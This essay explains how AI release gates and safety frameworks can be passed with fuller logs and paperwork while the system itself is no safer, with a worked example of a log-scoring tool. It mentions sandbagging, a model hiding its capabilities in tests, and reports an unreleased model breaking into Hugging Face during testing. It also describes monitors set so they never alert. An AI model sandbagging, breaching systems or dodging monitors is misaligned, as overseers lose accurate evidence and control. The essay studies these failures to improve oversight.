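# Passing AI Release Gates with Better Records Instead of Safer Systems

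## Why release gates ask for evidence, and how that can be exploited

At a release gate, a developer releases a system only if it meets stated criteria. In AI, the system is either a model (the trained network behind a product such as a chatbot) or an agent (a model with tools that can run code, send email or move money). The criteria usually come from the developer's safety framework, its published policy on which risks it tests for, which safeguards it requires and who approves a release. These policies began as voluntary promises. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in the first version of its framework in 2023 to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recounts that history and notes that such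 frameworks have since become a foundation for regulation, including California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

### Who decides, and on what

Anthropic's own specialists write a Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what deployment to allow. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, receive the report after that decision. They must approve it only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on comparison with the risks other developers pose.

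At OpenAI, an internal group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group oversees the *Preparedness Framework* and recommends safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reads one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, judges how much risk remains, and advises the leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to meet the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which meant stronger safeguards before release. Meanwhile, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework and that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead.

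At both companies, the people who decide have to rely on documents because they can't observe a system's underlying risk directly. Underlying risk is the probability and severity of harm from the system as people actually use it, whether or not anyone has measured it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a possible safety requirement that the yearly chance of the system causing an event with a thousand or more deaths must stay below one in ten million. No developer can run a system long enough to measure a rate that low. Developers can instead test samples of behaviour, reason from them, and write the reasoning down as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The decision then depends on evidence strength, which is how far the available evidence narrows the range of risks the system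 could plausibly have.

Reviewers cannot check a system that leaves no record. Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, points out that two safety tests can have the same success rate even if one kept the agent's tool calls, its permissions and the view its monitor had, while the other kept little beyond a success flag. Only the first lets a reviewer work out what the agent did and under whose authority. Drawing on earlier auditing work, Solozobov explains that checking a log against a rule has three possible results: the agent complied, the agent broke the rule, or the log lacks the information to tell. One missing field can make a whole class of rules impossible to check, however many other events the log contains.

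Outsiders need records even more. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld a bad finding. They want independent auditors with access to confidential material, because letting firms assess themselves has worked poorly in other industries.

It is reasonable for a release gate to require instrumentation (the logging, tracing and monitoring that records what a system does) and the resulting logs, reports, version identifiers and sign-offs. But a team can improve these records without changing the system.

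### Behaviour criteria and record criteria

A behaviour criterion is one that developers can meet only by changing what the system does or what something prevents it from doing. A common example is a cap on harmful actions, such as allowing an agent to delete a user's files without permission at most once in 500 simulated tasks. If the agent does this in twenty tasks, better logging will not bring it under the limit. Developers have to retrain it, restrict its permissions or add a safeguard that blocks the deletions.

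*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying and testing business agents, uses a stricter test. Because a language model's output varies from run to run, the method repeats each scenario three to five times and applies a measure called pass^k, which counts the scenario as passed only if the agent succeeds in all *k* trials. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten has about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of passing five independent trials. Its developers must make it more reliable to raise that figure. The method also forbids them to drop a failing test case just to make a build pass.

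A record criterion is met when a record exists or is complete, whatever the record shows. Suppose a gate requires every run's log to include the name of the monitor, the program that watched the agent for dangerous actions. An engineer can meet this requirement in an afternoon by adding a field to the log. The field may be useful, since without it nobody can tell which monitor, if any, was running. But the log would meet the criterion even if the monitor missed every attack.

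Behaviour criteria rely on records too, since a reviewer learns the number of deleted files from a test report. They differ from criteria that only ask for records because a bad result in the report can fail the release. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI*, calls ignoring this difference the "container fallacy", in which people see that a place for the evidence exists and assume that the evidence in it is sufficient. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), a release gate for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, guards against one version of this mistake. It sorts evidence into observed, declared, inferred and missing, and requires missing items to be marked as missing rather than given a default value. This prevents missing evidence from passing as a good result, but a complete set of observations can still show that the system behaves badly.

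The next version of a product may therefore improve in safety, in the evidence about its safety, in both or in neither. The table uses the example of a coding agent that sometimes deletes files it should leave alone.

| | Better evidenced | No better evidenced |
|---|---|---|
| **Safer** | The developer blocks deletions outside the agent's working folder and logs each blocked attempt. | The developer adds the same block but keeps no log of it and runs no new tests. |
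| **No safer** | The developer leaves the agent's permissions alone, and adds the monitor's name and a version number to every log. | The developer redesigns the settings page. |

A gate that checks only records gets two of these releases wrong. It holds back the agent with the unlogged block, although that agent now does less damage, and it passes the agent with fuller logs, although that agent deletes as many files as before. The first error delays the developer but is easy to fix, because the team can collect the missing evidence. The second is harder to notice, because nobody has a reason to recheck a release that passed. Solozobov's demonstration of an evidence score includes a synthetic pair of this kind, in which the gate blocks the raw version and passes the instrumented one. As Solozobov defines it, the score does not measure whether the behaviour was safe.

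### Four things that people call gaming

Improving the evidence for a release without making the agent safer can be legitimate, because the agent may already have been safe. People tend to use "gaming" for four quite different situations, and this first one deserves no blame.

Honest evidence-gathering reveals what was already true. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) describes an agent that reads a bill and then sends the account number on it to a payment tool, giving "in-3" as the basis for its action. An investigator without a key to these labels can correctly guess that "in-3" means the bill, but it is still a guess. Adding a table that links the label to the record turns the same answer into a supported finding, without changing the bill or the payment.

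A rating can depend heavily on the evidence required. *AgentStripes* (2026), which grades the maturity of AI agents in levels called stripes, assessed thirty software repositories. Nine earned no stripe, twenty earned one and one earned two. Under a stricter rule that accepted only stronger grades of evidence for every capability the gates check, and with the code unchanged, twenty-eight earned none and two earned one. This is intended, because the model is designed to rate demonstrated maturity, and it is defensible for that purpose. It becomes a problem when somebody assumes that a rise in level means the risk has fallen.

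*Drift* occurs when people put their effort into whatever the gate scores, often without deciding to. In a review of its first year under its framework, Anthropic (2026) reports that it once finished its evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and that the delay let its teams get better at drawing out the model's abilities. Had they finished on time, they would have met the rule with a worse test. The company later extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. It also admits that some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, although it thought it unlikely that this had hidden much. Because this is a company's account of itself, its admissions are easier to believe than its assurance that the lapses posed minimal risk. The admissions are still enough to show that meeting a deadline can conflict with testing well.

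In *deliberate box-filling*, for example, a team knows that the log must name a monitor, so it chooses one whose alarm threshold is too high to ever be reached. Every entry is true, since the monitor exists, ran, and is correctly named.

*Fabrication* means filing a report of tests that nobody ran, or the signature of a reviewer who never saw the file. It is the only one of the four that must involve a lie. This matters for the design of a gate because digital signatures, tamper-proof logs and authorship checks defend against forgery, and a box-filled log passes them all because it is authentic. A reviewer who reads only the file often can't tell box-filling from drift, or either of them from honest work on a safe system, so someone has to look at what the agent does to tell them apart.

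### Goodhart's law

The general pattern is known as Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, remarked that a pattern in past statistics is likely to break down once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes", as quoted in *Embedded Agency* (2019). Most people know a later, looser version, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) credits the social scientist Donald Campbell with having the idea first, and Campbell's law may suit release gates better. It holds that the more a society relies on a number for decisions, the more people will corrupt both the number and the process it was supposed to monitor.

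*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits the law into four mechanisms. In its notation, every possible state *s* has a true value *G(s)*, which the regulator cannot see, and a measured value *M(s)*, which it can. The regulator accepts any state with *M(s)* ≥ *c*. For a release gate, *s* is a release, *G* is its safety, *M* is its score on the criteria and *c* is the pass mark.

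In the *regressional* variant, *M* equals *G* plus random noise, so choosing high scores also means choosing lucky ones. Some of the best-documented releases will rank highly because their record-keeper happened to be tidy. This happens with any imperfect measure, even when nobody changes their behavior in response to the gate. The *extremal* variant concerns scores far outside the usual range, where the old relationship between measure and goal may no longer hold. For example, a system whose file is ten times as thick as any the reviewers have seen may not have been examined ten times as well.

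The *causal* variant comes closer to the problem of added records. Before a gate exists, good logs and safe agents may well occur together, because careful teams produce both. Once the gate requires logs, careless teams will produce them too, without making their agents any safer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) offers a parallel from language model training. If informative answers tend to be long, a scoring model may learn to favour length, and selecting by its scores then brings longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant's purest case is "metric manipulation", in which someone changes the measure directly and nothing else, as when a teacher raises the marks of pupils who have learned nothing.

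In the *adversarial* variant, another party with its own goals does the manipulating. One form is the cobra effect, named after the (possibly legendary) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. The developer's team finds another cause of the score, *Y*, that the regulator had ignored or assumed was constant, so roughly *M* = *G* + *Y*. A team that falls short of the pass mark can make up the difference by raising *G*, which may take months of retraining, or by raising *Y*, which may take an afternoon of logging, and either will get it through the gate.

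How much harm this causes is less clear. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the strong form becomes more likely when very large gaps between measure and goal are common enough (a long-tailed distribution). Nobody seems to have measured that distribution for release gates. Adding extra log fields can be an example of the weak form, wasting only an afternoon, but it becomes the strong form if the engineers who write them would otherwise have fixed the agent's permissions, or if customers trust the agent with more because it passed.

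### Rules on paper

Goodhart's law explains what happens to a number better than it explains why an organisation full of conscientious people can keep a file for years that does not describe its work. John Meyer and Brian Rowan's 1977 paper "Institutionalized Organizations" offers an explanation. It argues that organisations adopt many of their formal rules because lawmakers, professions and the public expect them, and that visible conformity brings legitimacy and money whether or not the rules help with the job. Where the rules get in the way, the organisation keeps them on paper and lets the work go on separately, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. It lasts because managers avoid close inspection and take one another's good faith for granted. Nobody needs to be cynical, because the categories an organisation reports can hide much of the gap between its rules and its work. A hospital,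 for example, can count the patients it has treated without recording how many it cured.

Michael Power took up the theme twenty years later in "The Audit Society", a study of the spread of auditing through British public life. Power argued that auditors seldom have the time or expertise to examine an activity itself, so they examine the system of controls around it, and organisations learn to produce whatever makes that system auditable. This can go wrong in two ways. The audit can stay decoupled from the work, as a ritual that leaves practice unchanged, or it can colonise the work, so that people begin to do whatever leaves a good trail. The first corresponds to box-filling and the second to drift. Neither problem is limited to offices. In 2006, Britain's Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft that had a completed safety case.

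AI developers have already built checks of the kind that Power described. Anthropic's policy provides for an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether the company kept to its main procedural commitments. The policy states that this review will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a company could pass it even after releasing a dangerous model. The policy also provides for outside experts to criticise the reasoning in the company's Risk Reports, but this deeper review is compulsory only when a report covers models that could automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information, or when the Trust asks for it.

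## Finding the requirements that records alone can satisfy

Safety frameworks don't label their clauses as behaviour criteria or record criteria, and one sentence often contains both. Someone applying a framework can sort them by asking what the easiest way to meet each requirement is, and whether doing that would change the system.

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, whose title states their conclusion. They used affordance analysis, which separates what a thing makes people do from what it merely allows. A reader without their training can do most of this analysis in five steps.

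### Reading a clause

1. Split the text into single duties, each with someone who must act and something they must do. Set aside whatever the developer only "aims" to do or "may consider", because doing nothing would satisfy it.
2. Look up the definitions and exceptions. A developer can escape a duty that covers only some models by deciding that its own model isn't one of them.
3. Write down the cheapest honest act that would meet the wording. Assume a team that is in a hurry but doesn't lie, since no wording holds against fabrication.
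4. Ask whether this act changes what the system does or what something prevents it from doing. If it changes neither, the clause is a record criterion.
5. If the act does change the system, ask who decides whether it has changed enough. When a fact outside the developer's control can settle the matter, such as an attack that succeeds or fails, the clause is a behaviour criterion. When the developer both sets the standard and judges whether it has met it, the clause is mixed.

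A requirement that records seem to satisfy can depend on a rule elsewhere in the same document, as one in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does. Under the framework's table of thresholds, OpenAI must halt further development of a model with "Critical" cyber capability until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Such a model could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The easiest way to end the halt is to write the specification, without changing the model, but a general rule a few pages later also requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, which a specification alone cannot do. Together, the two passages make a mixed requirement, because OpenAI also decides what counts as sufficient.

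This became a practical question in 2026. OpenAI had written in its April 2025 framework that it had no model at the Critical level and expected to update the framework before it had one. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that its Astra model might meet the Critical cyber threshold. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical two weeks later. It was rewriting the framework by then but still cited the 2025 version.

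### Six documents and their clauses

Anthropic's policy has changed most often. The company rewrote it in February 2026 and had amended it four times by July. Anthropic originally promised to pause if safeguards fell short. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead separates the company's plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow if others don't. The company argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development.

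A developer's own plans can fall well short of what it recommends. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends protection against well-resourced attackers, which would probably require roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and to advise policymakers on detecting the threats.

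One of the July amendment's five changes revised the threshold for automated AI research. The other four concerned reports: how many employees see the unredacted version, how recent its information must be, whether Anthropic discloses redactions, and whether outside reviewers may divide the work. These changes may be sensible, but none alters what a model does.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (third version, September 2025) defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. If a model has reached one of these levels, a governance body within the company must accept a safety case for it before general release.

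The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 included a clear behaviour criterion that barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing the bill, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this criterion and brought the law closer to California's.

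| Document | Requirement | Cheapest act that meets it | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Keep the filters against weapons misuse at least as robust as the company's first ones | Maintain filters of that strength | Behaviour |
| Anthropic | Follow the safeguards described in a Risk Report, or report noteworthy deviations | Report the deviation | Record |
| Anthropic | Obtain an outside review if a report covers "highly capable" models and the public version omits important information | Publish the information | Record |
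| OpenAI | Sufficiently minimise the risk before deploying a model with "High" capability | Add safeguards that the company's own advisers and leaders accept | Mixed |
| OpenAI | Choose a way to measure each safeguard, and a level it should reach | Choose a level that the safeguard already reaches | Record |
| Google DeepMind | Release a model at a critical level only after a governance body accepts the safety case | Add safeguards and write a case that the body accepts | Mixed |
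| Google DeepMind | Test models for early signs of critical capabilities | Run the tests | Record |
| EU Code | Go ahead only if the model's systemic risks are acceptable | Meet acceptance criteria that the developer has defined | Mixed |
| EU Code | Use safeguards that withstand attacks such as jailbreaking | Strengthen them until the attacks fail | Behaviour |
| EU Code | Have outside evaluators test the model, unless it is as safe as one already assessed | Argue that it is as safe | Record |
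| SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Publish a framework with few firm promises, and keep them | Mixed |
| SB 53 | Publish a summary of risk assessments with each new frontier model | Publish the summary | Record |
| RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Reuse the Californian one | Mixed |
| RAISE Act | Report safety incidents within 72 hours | File the report | Record |

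A record criterion can still be useful. A state agency can't investigate an accident that nobody has reported, and publishing the missing parts of a Risk Report is arguably better than showing them to one reviewer. Calling a clause a record criterion means only that compliance shouldn't be taken as a sign that the system has become safer.

You also can't predict what a company will do from the kind of clause it has to satisfy. In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Outside a few scenarios that depend on competitors, its policy had committed it only to "strongly consider" a pause, so the easiest way to comply would have been to consider one and continue releasing models.

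### Laws that enforce a developer's own words

SB 53 gives legal force to promises that developers write themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that the law provides for fines of up to $1 million per violation of a developer's own framework, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. A promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards would be much harder to break than a promise to block a named class of attack within an hour. Unless the regulator also judges the content of frameworks, the law gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to prefer the vaguer wording.

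Which document carries the legal duty also matters. Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* voluntary and handles legal definitions, such as California's, in separate documents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), released with Claude Opus 5.5, names one of them, the Frontier Compliance Framework. A reviewer who reads only the better-known policy may miss the text a regulator would enforce.

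METR (2025), an organisation that tests frontier models, has put a ready-made safety and security framework in the public domain, with sections on accepting risks, the effectiveness of safeguards, standards for testing, and independent assessors. This helps a small developer that would otherwise have to write one from scratch, but the same developer could adopt it in a day without changing its model. Its website can't show whether it then builds the testing team that the document describes.

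### Where frameworks do reach the system

These documents constrain a system mainly through capability thresholds and tests of safeguards. A capability threshold describes something dangerous that a model might be able to do. If a model reaches the threshold, its developer has to add protection or hold the model back, and fuller logs won't make the model less capable.

This works only if the tests find the capability. OpenAI tries to measure what a determined attacker could get out of a model, so it tests a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests, using the most capable settings and the best available supporting software. It treats the result as a lower bound, because later techniques may draw out more. These are good rules, and they make it harder to keep a model under the threshold by testing it badly. But if the model's scores on the automated tests stay below levels OpenAI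 chose in advance, its Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend nothing further.

During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Constantin reported that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring when it uses reinforcement learning to train models at least as capable as one called Sol, and it aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity. The monitoring requirement is close to one that records alone can satisfy, since even a poor monitor would meet it, but testers can check the 30-minute target by staging an incident and timing the alert.

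Tests of safeguards constrain companies more directly. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people to find such weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated attacker, compared its findings with those from the bounties it ran on its biological weapons filters between April and September, and declared the goal met in October. Anthropic could not have met this goal by adding a log field, because it had to match what outsiders found. But Anthropic itself wrote the report comparing the two sets of findings and decided which was more substantial. The automated attacker also improves safety only if engineers fix the weaknesses it finds.

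The OpenAI framework lists several claims that a developer might make about a model that could cause harm on its own initiative, and some are much easier to check than others. If the developer claims that the model cannot do damage because it lacks the necessary access, an engineer can test this by trying the forbidden action. It is harder to check a claim that the model applies human values in new situations and has shown "sufficiently minimal indications" of deception or scheming, because a weak test would also produce few indications. Gate designers should prefer the claim about access wherever the product allows it.

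### Who decides that the evidence is enough

Most mixed clauses depend on a word such as "adequate", "acceptable" or "sufficiently". Some discretion is unavoidable, because nobody can list every safeguard for capabilities that don't exist yet. Anthropic says this is why it replaced fixed lists of controls for future models with descriptions of the argument a developer should be able to make. It concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and suggests that third parties should eventually judge these arguments.

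For now, companies keep most of the discretion. OpenAI's leadership can reject its advisory group's recommendation on safeguards. The company will have outsiders test a model or its safeguards if it decides the release warrants it and good testers are available. Its framework applies only where an existing safeguards report doesn't cover the risks, and OpenAI expects most deployments to need few new safeguards or tests. Reusing a sound report saves time, but the decision that an old report still fits then matters as much as the report itself.

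OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm this rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Even under these conditions, OpenAI can use evidence about a rival's model to lower the protection required for its own.

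Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how much can depend on a definition. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress, so that two years' progress happens in one. If AI systems normally improved ninefold in a year by Anthropic's measure of effective scale, they would have to improve about 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year to meet the second test. To apply that test, somebody has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help.

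Anthropic revised the threshold in April and again in July. In July it said it would not count the threshold as met if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if AI tools were making that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. The company's stated reason, that the idea had proved hard to define, is believable. But a revision like this can immediately move a model from one side of a threshold to the other.

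In November Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold after all. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing in which the company based this decision on what it expected from future models. The day before, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had concluded, with some uncertainty, that this particular model did not meet the threshold, which Zinner notes is consistent with the company's decision.

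The difference affects when outside review is compulsory. Unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests a review, Anthropic needs one only when a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that the company has concluded crosses the threshold. Read literally, the policy would let Anthropic declare the threshold met and still have no model that requires a review under this rule. As a useful check on redactions, the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Trust can each declare a report significantly redacted, and at least 200 employees will have seen the full text.

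Publishing a bad result does not necessarily stop a release either. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent, found that it refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model in the comparison, and released it. This may have been reasonable, since the tests left out safeguards that Anthropic adds in the finished product, and ordinary misuse falls largely outside a policy about catastrophes. But the model would have passed a gate that required only publishing refusal rates, whatever those rates were.

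### Safeguards that better evidence can lift

Some rules make a developer add protection when it knows too little. Here better evidence alone can legitimately loosen the requirements.

The OpenAI framework has such a rule for sandbagging, which is when a model performs differently in safety tests than it would in real use, for example by hiding what it can do. OpenAI must either find a way of testing that overcomes the problem or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability. If a model scored 40% on a test of dangerous skills, but testers feared it could really reach 70%, OpenAI would have to treat it as above a 60% threshold for extra safeguards. If a better method later gave a trustworthy score of 45%, OpenAI could drop the extra safeguards without changing the model.

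Developers have acted on this kind of caution. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them, though it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold. Two months later, OpenAI also took the precaution of treating its ChatGPT agent as having High biological capability without definite proof that it did.

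This is a good way to design a gate because it penalizes ignorance in the people best able to reduce it, which gives them a reason to test properly. But when a developer lifts a safeguard after new tests, users receive the same model with fewer barriers. The risk was already low if the tests are right, and lifting the safeguard has raised it if they are wrong. The release is no safer either way, so a reviewer should not count the change as an improvement.

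The developer also has an interest in the results of the new tests. A team that wants to remove an expensive filter can keep trying test methods until one gives the result it wants. The gate's owner can prevent much of this by agreeing beforehand on which test will decide and which result would keep the filter in place.

A developer can also lift a precaution because the system has changed. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic temporarily set a wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it worked on filters that block fewer harmless requests. If engineers narrow the margin because the filters have become more accurate, a reviewer can test the new filters against the old ones.

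### What ratings of frameworks measure

Several outside groups score developers' documents. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. For each company and criterion, the raters gave a score, quotations, their reasoning and suggested improvements.

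The scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Seven of the twelve scored 0% on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive responsible for risk was also 0%. The raters say low scores may be natural in such a young field. Their more worrying finding is that vague commitments often leave outsiders unable to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it has kept its word.

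Under the study's scoring, a company that adopted its peers' best-scoring practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. On governance alone it would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%. Because the raters score what companies have written, a median company could make most of that gain by copying its rivals' clauses into its own framework. The raters list among their limitations that documented commitments may not match practice, and that they assess whether a commitment is present rather than how good it is.

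Rewriting a policy can lower its score just as easily. Anthropic's 34% predates its February 2026 policy, which withdrew promises that the company thought it could not keep alone. A rater who rewards firm commitments might well give the new policy a lower score. GovAI concluded that, on balance, it is better to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow, but it worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. A lower score could mean either that a company has become less careful or that it has become more candid.

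The raters still have a good case for scoring documents. When one company makes a specific promise, its rivals can no longer call such a promise impractical. Public scores put pressure on companies that care about recruiting and their relations with regulators, and those companies can use detailed scores to see what to fix. Regulators, investors and business customers learn where the gaps are. If a company writes down its limit on acceptable risk, outsiders can see when it later relaxes that limit. These benefits all come from clear commitments that people can check, so a high score is best taken as a sign that a framework is worth checking against practice.

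The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. In the December 2025 edition, thirteen companies averaged 40 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before, although the researchers had also revised the indicators. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. A company can earn a point by publishing how much energy it used for training, whether the figure is large or small. This suits an index of transparency, but it means a company could raise its score substantially by publishing facts it already had on file.

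Neither rating measures whether the safeguards work, and few people outside the companies can test this. The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026 by a panel of experts chaired by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that evidence on how well most risk management measures work in practice is still limited. Companies have described many controls that no one has checked against what happened after release.

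## A worked example: the same agent run blocked, then passed

Solozobov's open-source tool for scoring agent logs, released in July 2026, comes with a demonstration small enough to check by hand. In it, an agent uses a knowledge base to handle one billing exchange, and the log records a success. Solozobov wrote two versions of this log, a raw one and one with extra instrumentation. The tool's release gate blocks the raw version and passes the instrumented one, although the agent did exactly the same thing in both.

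### The twelve fields

The tool reads a log and fills in an "Evidence Sufficiency Card" with twelve fields.

| Field | What the records should show | Effect on the billing example |
|---|---|---|
| F01 | The purpose of the test and the release decision it supports | Held back neither version |
| F02 | Which tasks and data the test covered | Held back neither version |
| F03 | The exact model version and its provider | Completed by the added instrumentation |
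| F04 | The agent's prompt, supporting software and policy | Held back neither version |
| F05 | Its tools, sandbox and network permissions | Held back neither version |
| F06 | The raw messages, events and tool calls | Held back neither version |
| F07 | Who or what graded and monitored the run | Completed by the added instrumentation |
| F08 | Retries, errors and timeouts | Held back neither version |
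| F09 | A transcript and a way to find and replay the run | Incomplete in both versions |
| F10 | Notes on replaying the decision under other policies or conditions | Incomplete in both versions |
| F11 | Checks for leaked test answers and for cheating on the score | Held back neither version |
| F12 | The remaining uncertainty and what the evidence cannot support | Held back neither version |

A field earns 1 point if the evidence is present, 0.5 if it is partial and 0 if it is missing. The score is the total divided by twelve. Every field has the same weight, so naming the monitor counts as much as keeping every message the agent sent. The tool uses no language model to judge the log, and the same log always produces the same card.

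The card also gives one of three verdicts: insufficient, conditional, or sufficient for the named decision. Gaps in a few important fields, such as the model version or the grader's identity, keep the verdict at "conditional" or below, however high the score.

### The arithmetic

The raw log has four fields present, five partial and three missing:

(4 × 1 + 5 × 0.5 + 3 × 0) / 12 = 6.5 / 12 ≈ 0.542

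The instrumented log has six present, four partial and two missing:

(6 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0) / 12 = 8 / 12 ≈ 0.667

The passing record differs from the blocked one by four additions: a digest that identifies the exact model, a manifest for the scorer that graded the run, an explicitly named monitor, and recorded scores. These complete fields F03 and F07, one of which had been partial and the other missing, and so add 1.5 points to the total and 0.125 to the score.

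The exchange and its recorded outcome stay the same. Nobody retrained the agent, restricted its permissions or ran it again.

The gate has no numerical pass mark, either between 0.542 and 0.667 or elsewhere. In the demonstration it enforces a separate rule that F07 must be present, which the raw log breaks. If nobody has named the release decision that the run is supposed to support, the raw log's verdict also drops to "insufficient", and the gate would block it even without the F07 rule. The operator can therefore improve a log's verdict by typing a sentence that names the decision.

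The instrumented version passes only because the gate is set to allow "conditional" verdicts. It gets that verdict because F09 and F10 are still incomplete, and the tool's stricter setting would block it. That setting may be too strict to use, because it seems that no run can earn the top verdict in this version of the tool. F10 never scores more than half a point, since the tool doesn't verify claims about replay, and an incomplete F10 limits the verdict to "conditional". None of Solozobov's examples earns the top verdict.

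### Why it makes sense to block the raw log

The raw log records a success, but a reviewer can do very little with it. Without the exact model version, nobody can confirm that the team tested the model it is about to release. A product name isn't enough because, as *AgentStripes* notes, a provider can change the model without changing the name. The reviewer also can't tell whether "success" means the customer got the right answer or only that the program finished without crashing, because the log doesn't show what graded the run.

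*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* shows the value of such records more precisely. In its example, an agent pays a bill, and an investigator asks whether the account number appears in the user's original request, which earlier records contain it, and which of those records the agent cited as its basis. The investigator can find the number on the bill without the table that links the agent's label "in-3" to that bill, but needs the table to establish that the agent cited the bill. The original request is missing from the evidence in both cases, so the investigator can't say whether the user supplied the number. The citation is also the agent's own account of what it did, which is weaker evidence than a log kept by someone else.

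A reviewer who is uncertain about the agent can reasonably block the raw log without believing that the agent is dangerous. How much the missing records should change the reviewer's opinion of the agent is a separate question, which depends on how much more often safe releases have such records than unsafe ones do (a likelihood ratio).

### Where the mistake begins

The billing agent passed because the team added new fields to its log, so the pass doesn't show that the agent became safer. If the agent quoted the wrong charge in one exchange out of fifty before the change, it will make that error just as often afterward. But a manager who sees "blocked" on Monday and "passed" on Thursday will probably assume that somebody fixed the agent in between.

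The gate requires the grader or monitor to be identified, but it doesn't compare the recorded scores with any limit. A run scored as highly suspicious could therefore pass as easily as one scored as harmless. After a pass, the sensible next step is to read the scores, which wasn't possible with the raw log.

Solozobov acknowledges that a claim can pass or fail regardless of whether it is true, because the score measures whether someone could reconstruct a decision from the records. The cards list uses they don't support, including serving as the sole basis for approving a production release. Solozobov also acknowledges choosing the required evidence without validating the choice. The billing logs are synthetic, so they show how the gate works but not how often real teams pass it this way.

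The score also includes points for material from outside the log. The operator supplies F01, and F12 is the card's own statement of uncertainty. Solozobov scored a real log that a user of a coding agent had donated to a public collection. It received 5.5 points out of 12 (0.458), with full marks in three fields. Only one of those full marks came from the log, for its raw messages and tool calls. Without F01 and F12, the score would be 3.5 out of 10 (0.35).

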